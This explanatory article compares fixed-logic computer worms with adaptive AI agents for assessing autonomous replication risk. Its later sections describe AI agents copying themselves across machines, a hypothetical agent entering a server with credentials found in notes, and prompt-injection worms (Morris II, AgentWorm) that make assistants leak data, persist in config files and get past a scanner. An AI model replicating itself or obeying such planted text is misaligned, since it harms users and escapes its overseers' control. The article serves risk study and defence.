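# Adaptive AI agents and fixed computer worms in replication risk assessment

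## Computer worms, AI agents and replication risk

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one computer to another without a person's help. Worms first gained wide notice in 1988, and the largest have reached millions of machines. People who assess the risks of advanced AI worry about autonomous replication, in which an AI system sets up working copies of itself on computers that its developers do not control. They had no such outbreak to study, so their assessments often rely on what security researchers learned from worms. But nearly all the evidence about worms comes from programs whose attacks a person wrote in advance, whereas an AI system may work out its attacks as it spreads.

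### Basic terms

A host is any computer or connected device that a worm could reach, from a laptop to a hospital scanner. A vulnerability is a flaw or misconfiguration that lets an outsider do something the owner did not intend, and an exploit is the code or sequence of actions that uses it. Halstead and Righetti (2026) point out in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that finding a vulnerability and writing an exploit take different skills. A patch is a software update that removes the vulnerability. It protects only the hosts whose owners install it, and they may take months to do so. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know about, so it has no patch.

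Most worms also carry a payload, the code that does what the author wants on each machine, such as encrypting files or sending spam. The payload is separate from the code that spreads the worm, and a worm doesn't need one. Slammer, a 2003 worm, had no working payload but still disrupted networks with the volume of its traffic.

In *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms*, Weaver, Paxson and colleagues (2003) distinguish worms from viruses, which attach themselves to files and wait for a user to do something, but acknowledge that the line is not sharp. Many famous early "worms" travelled by email and needed someone to open an attachment. One of these, ILOVEYOU, reached perhaps 50 million systems in 2000. It hardly counts as a worm under the strict definition because it needed a person's help each time it spread, so anyone citing the historical record of worms should check how much of it consists of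 email worms.

### The cycle of a worm

A worm repeats four steps. It finds a host, enters it, copies itself there and starts the copy, which then searches for more hosts.

Worms differ in how they find hosts, copy themselves and start the new copy. Code Red in 2001 probed internet addresses more or less blindly, while the 1988 worm read the lists of other machines stored on each computer it entered. A worm may send its whole body along with the exploit, or it may make the victim's computer connect back and download the rest, as Blaster did. How the copy starts greatly affects how fast the worm spreads. If the exploit itself runs the worm's code, the copy starts almost at once, whereas a worm that waits for somebody to open a file or restart a machine may sit idle for days.

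A worm's early growth compounds because every copy looks for more hosts. Growth slows when most of the hosts the worm can enter are already infected.

### WannaCry

On 12 May 2017, a worm called WannaCry began spreading ransomware that encrypted victims' files and demanded $300 in bitcoin for their return. Ransomware usually arrived by email and spread slowly, but WannaCry spread by itself. It affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to *Investigation* (2017), a report on the attack by the National Audit Office, the British public auditor.

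Microsoft (2017) published an early analysis of how WannaCry spread. An infected machine scanned its local network and randomly generated internet addresses at the same time. It sent each address the same exploit, EternalBlue, which targeted a flaw in Windows file sharing. If the flaw was present, the exploit installed and ran the worm without anyone clicking on anything, and the new host began scanning too. If the machine was patched or ran Windows 10, the exploit failed, and the worm had few or no other ways to infect it.

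WannaCry used an exploit for this flaw that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it in April 2017 in a batch of the agency's hacking tools, a leak that Roberts (2017) covered in *Hackers Warn of ‘Microsoft Apocalypse’ After Latest NSA Leaks*. Microsoft had already issued the patch on 14 March, about a month before the leak and two months before the worm.

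Two months was evidently not long enough for every hospital to install the patch, even though NHS Digital, which ran national computer systems for England's health service, had sent alerts in March and April asking them to. The National Audit Office found that every health service organisation WannaCry infected had unpatched or unsupported copies of Windows. Most of the infected devices ran Windows 7, for which the patch was available. A minority ran Windows XP, which Microsoft had stopped supporting, though these machines got much of the attention afterwards. Better management of internet-facing firewalls would have protected organisations whether or not they had installed the patch.

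A peculiarity in the code stopped the outbreak. Before doing anything else, each new copy tried to contact a web address, a long string of gibberish that nobody had registered, and quit if it got an answer. Otherwise it went ahead. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher who wrote under the name MalwareTech, describes in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017) how he obtained a sample on the Friday afternoon, saw the strange address and registered it. He did this routinely, and had registered several thousand such addresses in the previous year, because it makes it possible to count the infected machines that connect and warn their owners.

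Hutchins did not know until the evening that registering the address had stopped the worm. A colleague who read the code at first reported that the registration had triggered the encryption, which caused some panic, while another researcher had just announced the opposite. Hutchins then ran the sample on a test machine, where it did nothing while the address was reachable and encrypted the files when he cut off access. Official accounts date the kill switch to the evening, but it took effect in the afternoon, when the address went live. The worm therefore spread freely for six or seven hours and infected about 230,000 systems in that time, according to the figures that Halstead and Righetti use.

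Hutchins came to think that the address check was a clumsy defence against researchers. Some laboratory set-ups answer every address lookup, even for addresses that do not exist, so an answer from an unregistered address suggests that somebody is studying the program. WannaCry used a single address, the same in every copy, so registering it made every new copy behave as if it were in a laboratory. This was mostly an accident on the part of the worm's creators. Kryptos Logic's *WannaCry* (2017), a follow-up from the company Hutchins worked for, disputes the popular story that he was an accidental hero, because looking for such addresses was his job and only the effect was a surprise.

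The kill switch left the worm on machines that already carried it. Those machines could still break into others, but the new copies contacted the address and quit. Over roughly two weeks, Kryptos Logic logged connections from about 727,000 internet addresses and estimated that the switch had made 14 to 16 million infections harmless. That estimate comes from the firm that ran the switch, and it includes reinfections of the same machines, so it isn't a count of computers saved. The protection could also fail. Attackers flooded the servers behind the address with traffic, and if those servers had gone down, new copies would have started encrypting again. Some networks blocked the address as suspicious, which reactivated the worm on machines inside them, and Microsoft had to ask administrators to unblock it.

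Within about a day, altered versions of the worm appeared that called different addresses. Researchers registered those addresses too, and the new versions hardly spread. MalwareTech had warned that the worm's authors could simply delete the check and try again, but a person had to make that change. The copies already released faced the same obstacle everywhere, and none could change its own code to get around it.

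### AI agents and what it takes to copy one

A language model on its own receives text and produces text. It becomes an agent when someone places it in a loop where it requests an action through a tool, such as running a command, receives the result and chooses its next action. The harness is the ordinary software that makes this possible by giving the model its tools, memory and instructions. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) reports on an AI-driven worm that the researchers built and released inside an isolated test network. It describes a harness with three parts: a core that feeds each observation back to the model, a memory that stores what the agent has found out, and tools for opening sessions on other machines and moving files.

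Guan and colleagues describe small models losing track of a password before they need it or repeating an attack that has already failed. The harness, the software around the model, can make up for some of this by keeping notes and showing the model the relevant ones when it needs them. A model's poor result in one harness is therefore weak evidence of how it would perform in a better one.

A model's parameters, usually called its weights, are a very large set of numbers that store everything it learned in training. Some companies keep the weights on their own servers and let customers send in requests, so the company can refuse a request or close an account. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run it without the developer's involvement, and nobody can withdraw it afterwards. The Toronto team's worm used an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics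 processor, the kind of chip on which most such models run.

For an AI agent to replicate, a new machine must have the weights, the harness, and hardware able to run them. A file of weights alone is not a replica, nor is a harness with no model to call. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) takes this view in one test from *RepliBench*, its collection of tasks for measuring replication ability. The agent has to get a set of weights running on other machines together with an agent script, and the testers check whether the copy can then do the same task again.

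An AI agent that copies its own model must transfer far more data than a worm. Slammer fitted into a single network packet, whereas the weights of even a small model run to gigabytes, and most hosts could not run them at a useful speed. The agent can instead install only the harness on a weak machine and have it send queries to a model running elsewhere. Such a copy counts as a replica because it can continue the spread, but it depends on its connection to the model.

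An AI system could also replicate without behaving like a worm. AISI lists four abilities that replication would require: obtaining the weights, deploying them on new systems, getting the money or computing power to run them, and keeping all of this for extended periods. A system with money could rent servers instead of breaking into them. Obtaining the weights is largely not a problem for an open-weight model, since they are free to download. The comparison with worms applies only when the system gets its machines by breaking into them.

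### Why assessors turned to worms

For that case, worms were the obvious place to look, partly because they offered a record of real outbreaks. Halstead and Righetti list seventeen major worm attacks between 1999 and 2017, with estimates of the number of systems infected ranging from about 21,000 to about 50 million. Many of these estimates are rough; for one worm, the range is one million to 50 million.

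Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002), in *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, fitted a mathematical model to the spread of Code Red. Researchers can use such a model to study worms that nobody has released. Code Red took roughly 12 hours to saturate the hosts vulnerable to it. Weaver and colleagues report that it could have taken two hours with cleverer scanning or a more widespread vulnerability, and that a version that sent probes as fast as its connection allowed could have taken under 15 minutes.

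Finally, defenders had decades of practice. Microsoft introduced regular patching in 2003 in response to worms, email providers learned to filter attachments, and researchers built devices that detect and throttle the unusual traffic of a machine scanning for targets. Major outbreaks became much rarer after 2005, probably in large part because security improved.

There were no outbreaks of rogue AI replication to count, and AISI, in presenting its own tests, called empirical evaluations of the ability relatively scarce. Borrowing from worms was therefore reasonable, and probably better than guessing. But it brought in the assumption that the replicating program does not adapt after release, which specialists on worms tend to state openly. Halstead and Righetti, who study people using AI to write worms, limit their risk model to worms that cannot act as agents and rewrite their own code after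 release.

### Two borrowed conclusions

Comparing AI agents to computer worms suggests two reassuring conclusions. The first is that defenders can recognise a known worm wherever it appears by using signatures, which are fixed patterns in a program's code, traffic or behaviour. Microsoft added detection for WannaCry to its antivirus software during the attack. Two weeks later, Kryptos Logic reported that most antivirus products blocked the worm, and attributed the continuing infections to machines with outdated protection or none. Signatures work because a worm's copies are alike, so a pattern taken from one captured sample matches the others. Applied to AI, the reasoning is that someone will catch an early replica, extract its signature and distribute it, and that the signature will still match later replicas.

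Analysts can also put a limit on a worm's reach. A worm with one exploit can enter only the hosts that have the matching vulnerability, which make up its susceptible population. Code Red attacked a Microsoft web server program that ran on an estimated ten million machines. It infected about 360,000, and Weaver and colleagues cite evidence that these may have been essentially all the vulnerable machines open to the public internet. For WannaCry, Halstead and Righetti put the upper limit at around 400 million computers, assuming nobody had installed the patch. Analysts can use such a number to calculate a bounded-impact estimate, which is a ceiling on the spread or the damage, and each patched machine lowers that ceiling.

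Guan and colleagues write that patching a worm's finite set of flaws has always been enough to interrupt its spread. WannaCry suggests that this claim is too strong, since patching protects only the hosts that receive it, and a great many had not. A limit on infections also does not necessarily limit the harm. The National Audit Office reports that WannaCry infected 34 hospital trusts in England and disrupted another 46 that were not counted as infected, some because they had shut down their own systems as a precaution. Still, counting vulnerable hosts is a sound way to set an upper limit on infections by a worm whose ways in are all known. To apply this method to an AI agent, an assessor would have to list the vulnerabilities that the agent can exploit, count the hosts that have them, and assume that the list will not grow once the agent is running.

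## Fixed propagation logic

It is usually safe to assume that the list will not grow for a conventional worm, because the worm's author writes it. A worm has fixed propagation logic if its rules for choosing and entering hosts are set before release and stay the same unless a person changes them. The rules can be elaborate. They may make the worm act differently on Windows XP and Windows 7, wait for a certain date, or pick addresses at random, but the author has already written the response to every condition the worm can detect.

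Let h be everything a copy of the worm has observed so far and r a random number. The copy's next action is R(h, r), where the function R is the same in every copy throughout the outbreak. Two copies may still behave quite differently because they run on different networks and draw different random numbers.

A constant R is not enough to define fixed logic. Someone with the code must also be able to write down the worm's methods in advance. Without this second condition, an AI agent would count as fixed too, because a language model whose weights never change is also a function from what it has received to what it does next. In a conventional worm, R contains the methods of attack as code, and an analyst with a sample can list them. Guan and colleagues call this encoded logic, and contrast it with generated logic, where a model composes the attack after examining the target. Nobody can list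 those attacks by reading the model's weights.

### Targets, routes and failures

The worm's propagation rule includes which hosts it tries, which routes it has, and what it does after a failure. Each can be fixed or open independently of the others.

The choice of hosts is the least fixed part even in simple worms. WannaCry generated random addresses, so even its developers could not have predicted which machines a given copy would try, although the procedure for picking them never varied. The most fixed part is usually the set of routes, meaning complete ways into a host, such as an exploit, a stolen password or a misconfiguration. WannaCry had essentially one. After a failure, a worm with fixed logic can give up, retry later or try the next route on its list. A worm with an open response would use what it learned from the failure to work out something that was not on the list.

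Many of the best-documented worms are unlike WannaCry, though people tend to have something like it in mind when they speak of worms in general.

### The Morris worm

Spafford (1988), in *The Internet Worm Program*, used decompiled code to reconstruct how the Morris worm worked within a few weeks of its appearance in November 1988. The worm, written by Robert Tappan Morris, tried up to three routes into each host, in order. The first was a service that let machines run commands on other machines that trusted them. The second was a flaw in a program that gave out information about users, and the third was a debugging option that many administrators had left switched on in their mail software. As soon as one route worked, the worm marked the host as infected and skipped the others. It used a different mark for hosts it could not infect, such as machines of the wrong type.

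The Morris worm also guessed passwords in stages. It began with blank passwords and simple variations on the user's name, which Spafford says might unlock as many as 30% of accounts where people were careless. Then it tried a built-in list of 432 words, and after that the dictionary stored on the machine. When it found a password, it tried that person's accounts on other computers, since people often reused passwords.

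Morris had written every stage of this seemingly resourceful behavior beforehand. The worm could infect VAX and Sun 3 computers, but its exploit for the user-information program worked only on the VAX. On a Sun 3, the exploit crashed the program because Morris had not included exploit code for that machine. No copy could write the missing code, however often the attempt failed. After 12 hours, a copy would erase its record of which hosts were infected or immune, and could then attack the same machines again in the same way.

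The worm could not correct mistakes in its propagation rule. A copy that had run out of new hosts elsewhere kept infecting machines on its own local network at every pass. Duplicate copies accumulated until some computers could do no other work, and this overload was the first sign most administrators noticed. A less disruptive worm would probably have lasted longer, but the copies could not detect that the overload was exposing them.

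A worm's author could give it many more routes. A script that tried a thousand exploits in turn against each host would be far more dangerous than WannaCry, but its logic would be just as fixed, because after each failure it would only move to the next exploit on the list. Identifying the host's software first and selecting the matching exploits would save time without adding a route.

The case is less clear if the script can combine parts. With 50 building blocks and chains of four steps, there are 50⁴, or 6.25 million, possible sequences. An analyst could still list the blocks but could hardly test every chain. Most chains would do nothing, but a few might work in ways the worm's author never thought of. There is no obvious number of blocks at which the worm's methods stop being a fixed list.

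### Stuxnet

Stuxnet, discovered in 2010, seems to be the clearest case of a worm selecting its target. In the security company Symantec's *W32 Stuxnet Dossier*, Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011) found that it was built to sabotage only a very particular industrial system. It looked for a certain model of Siemens controller connected to at least 33 frequency converters (devices that set motor speed) made by a Finnish or an Iranian manufacturer. It carried two nearly identical sabotage sequences and chose between them based on which manufacturer had more devices connected.

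The code that spread the worm was much less selective than its payload. It could travel on removable drives, through shared folders, through two Windows flaws, through a password built into Siemens's database software, and inside engineers' project files. By late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected hosts, around 60% of them in Iran. Falliere and colleagues traced 12,000 infections to five organisations, and regard the spread beyond the intended target as collateral damage. A risk assessor can therefore infer little from a narrow payload about how many machines a worm will enter.

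Stuxnet tested its surroundings against conditions its developers had set. Before using one of its Windows exploits, it checked the date, the age of the antivirus definitions and the dates of certain system files. The developers had also fitted the worm to its target before release. Falliere and colleagues think this would have required the plant's design documents, a replica to test on, and perhaps six months' work by five to ten core developers. The computers used to program industrial controllers were unlikely to have an internet connection, so the worm had to carry everything it needed for the sabotage. It also contained a third sequence, for a different family of controllers, that was either disabled or unfinished. A copy of Stuxnet could not complete this sequence the way an engineer could have.

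### Conficker and its operators

Conficker appeared in November 2008, four weeks after Microsoft patched the Windows flaw it exploited. The first version spread only through that flaw. The second emerged around the end of December. According to Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009), in *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points*, it also copied itself to USB drives and got into shared folders by trying a list of more than 240 common passwords. They suspect these additions did much to help it spread. They estimate that the first version had under one million active infections and the second under three million.

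Conficker's authors wrote the new routes themselves; copies of the first version did not discover them. The authors had also built a way to send new programs to machines already infected. Each day, every copy calculated the same list of 250 web addresses from the date and checked whether any offered a file, so the authors needed to register only one. A digital signature ensured that the copies would run only the authors' files.

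Defenders worked out how Conficker calculated its 250 daily addresses and blocked them. In March 2009 a third version replaced those addresses with a pool of 50,000, spread over 110 top-level domains (endings such as .uk or .fr), and added a channel through which infected machines could pass files to one another. *Conficker C Analysis* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) estimates that this version left as little as 15% of the second version's code unchanged, and suggests that the new address scheme may have been a direct response to the blocking. The worm's writers were evidently following technical news as well. They had used a brand-new cryptographic algorithm whose published code turned out to contain a flaw, and the third version included the designers' correction.

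Over those months Conficker gained new routes and got around a countermeasure, as an adaptive program would. The worm and its authors together can fairly be called adaptive, but they adapted only as fast as a few programmers could work. About six weeks passed between the first and second versions, and nine between the second and third. Defenders could also try to cut the authors off from their copies, which is why the two sides fought over web addresses. Any estimate of such a worm's reach needs a date, because it holds only until the next release.

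### Changes of form and changes of strategy

A polymorphic worm changes its own bytes with each copy, for example by encrypting itself with a new key, but every copy attacks in the same way.

Porras and colleagues found that the content of Conficker's attack packet varied even when the same machine attacked repeatedly, so comparing the bytes could not distinguish the worm's first version from its second. They then ran the embedded code in an emulator, a program that imitates a computer, and counted the steps it took. The count was always between 84,195 and 84,231 for the first version and between 85,047 and 85,083 for the second. Although the bytes varied, the code followed almost exactly the same procedure to attack the same flaw, and the same patch stopped it every time.

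Changing a worm's form can make it harder to recognise, but only a change of strategy lets it infect hosts it could not infect before. Conversely, an AI agent could use an identical harness on every machine while its attacks all differed.

### Stolen credentials

NotPetya, released in June 2017, used exploits from the same leak as WannaCry. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected Windows machines and used them to log in to other machines with ordinary administration tools. A fully patched computer could therefore be infected because somebody with administrator rights had logged in to an infected one nearby. NotPetya's code was as fixed as WannaCry's, but a count of unpatched machines would have missed many of the hosts it could enter. Its creators may not have foreseen how far it would spread either. Halstead and Righetti describe it as designed to confine its damage to Ukraine,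 yet it did severe harm around the world.

Shai-Hulud takes this much further and is the hardest case for drawing a clear line between fixed and adaptive worms. It first appeared in September 2025 and spreads through npm, the public registry where JavaScript programmers download packages of ready-made code. When someone installs a poisoned package, a script runs automatically and searches the computer for credentials. If the script finds a key for publishing on npm, it adds the worm to the packages that the key's owner can publish and releases them as new versions. Everyone who installs one of those versions is exposed in turn.

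Shai-Hulud fits the definition of a worm only loosely, because the package has to be installed. But a build server, a machine that assembles software automatically, often does the installing and may fetch new versions unattended. Shai-Hulud is therefore much closer to a true worm than ILOVEYOU was.

A worm with fixed propagation logic can spread very fast. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' security research team, describes a wave on 11 May 2026 that began with 84 malicious files in 42 packages from TanStack, a widely used set of web development tools, published within six minutes. By the end of the day the worm had reached 169 npm packages, including some for enterprise automation, aviation data and the AI company Mistral. Eight days later, attackers who had taken over a single maintainer's account published 639 malicious versions of 323 packages in about an hour. A variant called CHAINDROP followed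 in August. Elastic Security Labs' *Shai-Hulud strikes again* counted over 400 compromised packages when it was written, while TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* took its much higher figure from the security company Aikido.

A worm like Shai-Hulud spreads by using stolen keys that really do permit publication, through a registry that is working as intended, so software patches don't determine whom it can reach. IntelFusions' *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems* (2026) reports the view of responders at the security firm Sygnia that stolen credentials replace movement from machine to machine. One build server may hold the keys to source code, cloud services and live systems. To work out the worm's reach in advance, an assessor would have to know which keys were on which computers and what each of them opened. Nobody has that information, and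 it would be out of date within a day. Shai-Hulud is therefore a stronger counterexample than WannaCry to the claim by Guan and colleagues that patching has always been enough.

The code, however, is as fixed as any worm's. Elastic Security Labs found that CHAINDROP's main file was identical, apart from its filename, in the packages the attackers had poisoned themselves and in those the worm poisoned afterwards. The worm published itself only if a stolen key could change packages and worked without a second login factor. If a key failed either test, the worm could not work around it. To send out stolen data, it had three channels, which it tried in a set order. *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that by September the worm was checking a list of 469 places for credentials. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Is Shai-Hulud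 back?* that in the same month a payload researchers had already documented turned up in four new package releases after a gap of 111 days.

The May wave also shows that the new ideas came from people rather than from the worm. Earlier waves had begun with a stolen or phished credential. This time the attackers combined three weaknesses in TanStack's automated build system, none of which would have been enough alone. The worm did not repeat this attack. Unit 42 found that the packages the worm went on to infect that day carried the same kind of install script as in an April wave. On 12 May the worm's source code became public, which allowed other people to make new versions, and copycats soon did.

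### Methods and materials

Shai-Hulud is easier to make sense of if one separates a worm's methods from the materials it uses them on.

CHAINDROP's method, "find a publishing key and use it", is in its code, and defenders can act against it. Version 12 of npm, for example, blocks install scripts by default, although CHAINDROP could also start when a developer opened an infected project in certain programming tools. Its materials are the keys, which it finds only as it spreads. The Morris worm and NotPetya depended on materials in the same way. The Morris worm, for instance, guessed a password and tried it elsewhere. WannaCry needed no such materials, which is why counting vulnerable machines works so well for assessing it.

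"Fixed" is therefore a matter of degree. A worm is less fixed the more its reach depends on what it happens to find, the more ways its methods can combine, and the more often its operators send it new ones. Real worms were never as simple as the fixed-worm template, and some of the difficulty of setting limits on AI agents existed before the agents did. In 1988 the Morris worm already had many routes, stole passwords and went on to a second attack when the first one failed, so these abilities do not make a program adaptive in the sense that matters here. In all of these outbreaks, the copies used only methods that people had given them.

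## Adaptive, goal-directed propagation

A program propagates adaptively if it works out its targets and routes while it is running, for whatever machine it has reached, and revises them after a failure. An ordinary worm's developer makes these choices before release.

Such a program chooses a target using what it has learned about the network, for instance that one machine holds the backups for all the others. It improvises a route by working out a way into the particular host. Recognising that a host has a well-known flaw, recalled from training, still counts as improvising, because nobody could have determined that route by inspecting the model's weights before release. To revise its plan, the program has to use the reason an attempt failed, not just the fact that it failed.

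The choice of targets matters least to the definition, because a program with a single exploit could enter only hosts with the flaw it exploits, however well it chose among them. By contrast, a program that improvises routes and revises its plans could enter machines that its author did not prepare it to enter.

### One host, step by step

Suppose an agent is running on a receptionist's laptop at a veterinary practice, with instructions to put a working copy of itself on the practice's file server. It first observes that the server offers the laptop some shared folders and a web page for managing backups. The page looks old, so the agent guesses that the backup software still has a flaw that its maker fixed years ago. It tries to use the flaw and fails, but the error message gives a recent version number. The agent records the attempt, the result and the version.

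The error message helps the agent revise its plan more than the failure alone would. Somebody evidently keeps this server up to date, so other old flaws are also unlikely to work, and the agent now has a better chance of getting in with a carelessly stored password than through unpatched software. It goes back to observing, this time on the laptop, and finds setup notes that a contractor left there, with a login for the server. It uses the login and starts the copy.

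A fixed worm with an old exploit and a routine for stealing passwords might have tried the same routes in the same order and entered the same server, so one success can't show which kind of program was responsible. But the agent revised its estimate of every other route's chance of success after the first failure, and it found the second route in a note, written in ordinary prose, that the agent's author did not know existed.

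"Adaptive" describes how a program chooses its next step, and that choice can still be wrong. If the error message had given the wrong version, the agent would have dropped a route that worked, while a simpler worm that tried everything would have got in.

### What "goal-directed" has to mean

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would change its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, if its actions had different effects. A system that meets this condition can be called "goal-directed" even if it has no desires. The paper uses "agent" for mice and firms as well as software.

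Kenton and colleagues give the example of a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves the way it intends with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it heads right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, against 0.30 if it heads left. If the cheese were instead on the right with probability 0.1, the two figures would swap, and a mouse that wanted the cheese would start heading left once it found this out. They contrast the mouse with a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe but would not change if the pipe were wider.

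On an unpatched network, WannaCry looks goal-directed because it does more or less what a program with the goal of infecting machines would do. Once the machines are patched, it no longer looks goal-directed, because it keeps sending them the same exploit.

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree. They measure how much better one can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal than by assuming that it chooses at random. For example, suppose a mouse has two possible moves and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction based on the goal gives its moves an average log probability of −0.50, and assuming random choice gives −0.69, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves.

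In a small simulated world, MacDermott and colleagues made a task easier by enlarging the area that counted as the goal. The policy was still optimal, but its score for that goal fell because many other policies would now have done well too. By the same reasoning, a program that infects every machine on a highly vulnerable network gives little evidence that it is pursuing a goal. The score also holds only for the conditions in which it was measured, so WannaCry might score well until machines were patched. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that deliberately changing the conditions, as Kenton and colleagues do, may help to distinguish real goals from ones that merely fit the behaviour so far.

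### Adapting before release and adapting at run time

A thermostat is not an agent under the criterion in *Discovering Agents*, because it would operate as before if somebody altered the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent.

An ordinary worm follows fixed rules, as a thermostat does. Conficker's developers, for instance, adapted it by releasing new versions. An adaptive worm can adjust while it is running. It can respond to a closed route on a machine its developer has never heard of, and can continue to do so after the developer is arrested.

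Run-time adaptation has drawbacks for the attacker too. Each replica learns only from its own failures unless replicas share what they learn. Conficker's developers could send the same improvement to every copy they could still reach. A replica that relies on a remote model also stops adapting when it loses its connection to that model.

Language models don't fit the criterion neatly. Kenton and colleagues hold that most systems trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) are not agents once training ends, because their policy is then frozen. A language model's weights are also usually frozen while it runs. Yet the agent at the veterinary practice changed course, because its harness fed the failure back to the model. It makes more sense to apply the criterion to the model and harness together over a whole run, treating each attempt as a trial from which the program can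 learn. Kenton and colleagues treat their mouse in much the same way when they imagine putting it in the maze repeatedly.

### The closed-route test

All this suggests a practical test: close the route that the program is using and see whether it finds another.

When the tester closes the program's first route, another way in must remain, since otherwise the program would fail whether or not it could adapt. The program must also be able to detect that the first route has closed, and the replacement must be one that its author did not supply. Without that last condition, the Morris worm would pass, because it tried a second route when the first one failed. Since an agent's routes cannot be listed in advance, the tester would have to close several in turn and see how long the program keeps finding replacements.

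Chance can also mislead the tester. A language model may act differently in two identical runs, so a new route after the closure may have nothing to do with the closure. For example, a program might log in with a stolen password in three runs out of ten while an unpatched flaw is available, and in nine out of ten once the flaw is gone. The rise from three to nine would be evidence of adaptation, but a single login would prove very little.

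A program doesn't have to want to spread for its propagation to count as adaptive and goal-directed. If a person instructs an agent to copy itself to as many machines as possible, and it finds a new route whenever one closes, its spread qualifies. When a system takes its goal from an instruction, MacDermott and colleagues include that instruction in what they measure its behaviour against. The likelihood of an outbreak depends heavily on whether an AI system might start spreading without being told to, but this makes much less difference to the people trying to stop one.

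### Morris II

Researchers have called several self-copying prompts "AI worms", but spreading through AI does not necessarily make a prompt adaptive. *Prompt Injection 2.0* (2025), a survey of attacks that plant instructions in the text an AI model reads, describes such worms as having "the adaptability of AI" and gives the example of Morris II, named after the 1988 Morris worm.

Morris II is a worm in the form of an email. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) tested it in *Here Comes The AI Worm* on an AI email assistant they had built. The assistant stores incoming mail and looks up related messages whenever it drafts a new one, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. If it looks up the worm, the worm's text instructs the model to repeat that text in the draft and to add private details from the user's other mail. When the user sends the draft, the recipient's assistant stores it and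 the cycle repeats.

The researchers took 100 emails from each of 20 employees of Enron, the energy company whose emails are a standard research dataset. They added the worm to each employee's store and had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash write 3,000 drafts. When the assistant consulted 20 stored emails at a time, the worm copied itself and leaked data in about one in five of the replies and expanded drafts. It succeeded less often when the assistant wrote an email from a subject line alone. In simulated chains of 20 assistants, where the worm was always among the emails consulted, it worked more than 90% of the time through the eleventh assistant, then became less reliable. The published version, *Here Comes the AI Worm* (Cohen, 2025), reports that each infected assistant compromised 20 others within one to three days.

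All of this happened in a laboratory. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the work shows such a worm is feasible, but that nobody had observed one on public email systems. It adds that "zero-click", the usual description of Morris II, means only that the recipient doesn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. The assistant must still store the message, retrieve it and act on it automatically.

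Morris II adapts in none of the three ways. The user and the email program decide where each message goes, and the prompt has no influence on this. Its route is always the same. Cohen and colleagues counted a replication only when the output contained the worm's instructions word for word, so a copy with altered instructions would not have counted. The researchers tried out different openings themselves, and a copy with a poor opening could not have swapped it for a better one. With the assistant set to consult 70% of the stored mail, it retrieved a version that began with Wikipedia's introduction to Enron 77.1% of the time, and one that began with friendly greetings only 19.5% of the time.

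The researchers also built a filter that blocks any draft resembling the text the model has just read. It caught every worm in their main test and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless messages. The filter effectively stops Morris II from spreading, because the worm relies entirely on the model copying its text into new messages. The model uses its flexibility to write a plausible email around that text.

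### AgentWorm

AgentWorm, first released as ClawWorm, is a harder case because the assistants it infects can do much more than draft emails. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) targeted OpenClaw in *AgentWorm*. OpenClaw is open-source software for running a personal AI agent with access to files, commands and messaging accounts, and it had more than 40,000 active installations. The worm is again a piece of text. It gets an agent to write the worm's instructions into the configuration file that the agent loads at the start of every session. The agent then runs the payload each time it starts up and passes the text to other agents in shared channels.

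Zhang and colleagues ran 2,250 trials on an isolated network, with five models, three payloads and three delivery methods. In 63% of the trials, the worm got into the configuration file, ran its payload and passed itself on. The rate ranged from 40% with Kimi-K2.5 to 84% with Minimax-M2.5. Delivery through an add-on from OpenClaw's public marketplace worked best, at 82%, compared with 55% for a direct message and 51% for a link to a web page.

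The researchers also followed chains of infection for up to five hops. Chains that used the add-on averaged 4.8 hops, and chains that used direct messages averaged 3.0. Models reworded the direct messages as they passed them on, which made the messages worse at spreading. An order from a "coordinator", for example, tended to become a suggestion from a peer.

An infected agent adapts its persuasion to its target. If the target hesitates, the agent writes a follow-up to suit the reply, and if the whole conversation fails, it can start again, up to three attempts in all. With DeepSeek-V3.2, the success rate rose from 54% on the first attempt to 78% after the retries. Repetition alone might explain the increase. Three independent attempts with a 54% chance each would succeed at least once about 90% of the time (1 − 0.46³), and for all five models the actual improvement was smaller than this kind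 of calculation predicts. The comparison is rough because some targets were harder to persuade than others. Still, Zhang and colleagues note that simply repeating the interaction helps, and they did not test the effect of the rewording separately.

The routes stayed as the researchers had set them. When they tested the worm on Hermes Agent, a similar system from another developer, the system's security scanner blocked the original payloads every time. The researchers, not the infected agents, then rewrote the worm to get past the scanner, and the new version succeeded in 57% of trials.

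Zhang and colleagues came close to a closed-route test when they turned on OpenClaw's sandbox, which confines an agent's actions to a temporary environment. Changes to the configuration file then disappeared at the end of the session, and the success rate fell to zero. But they counted a trial as a success only if that file changed, so they could not have detected an infection by another route.

In AgentWorm, the infected agent adapts its wording, but the worm's text fixes the rest and confines the agent to one way of spreading. A text that stated only the aim might exploit much more of the agent's ability to plan. The worm would not need to carry its own model, because an OpenClaw agent already has one, along with a memory and tools.

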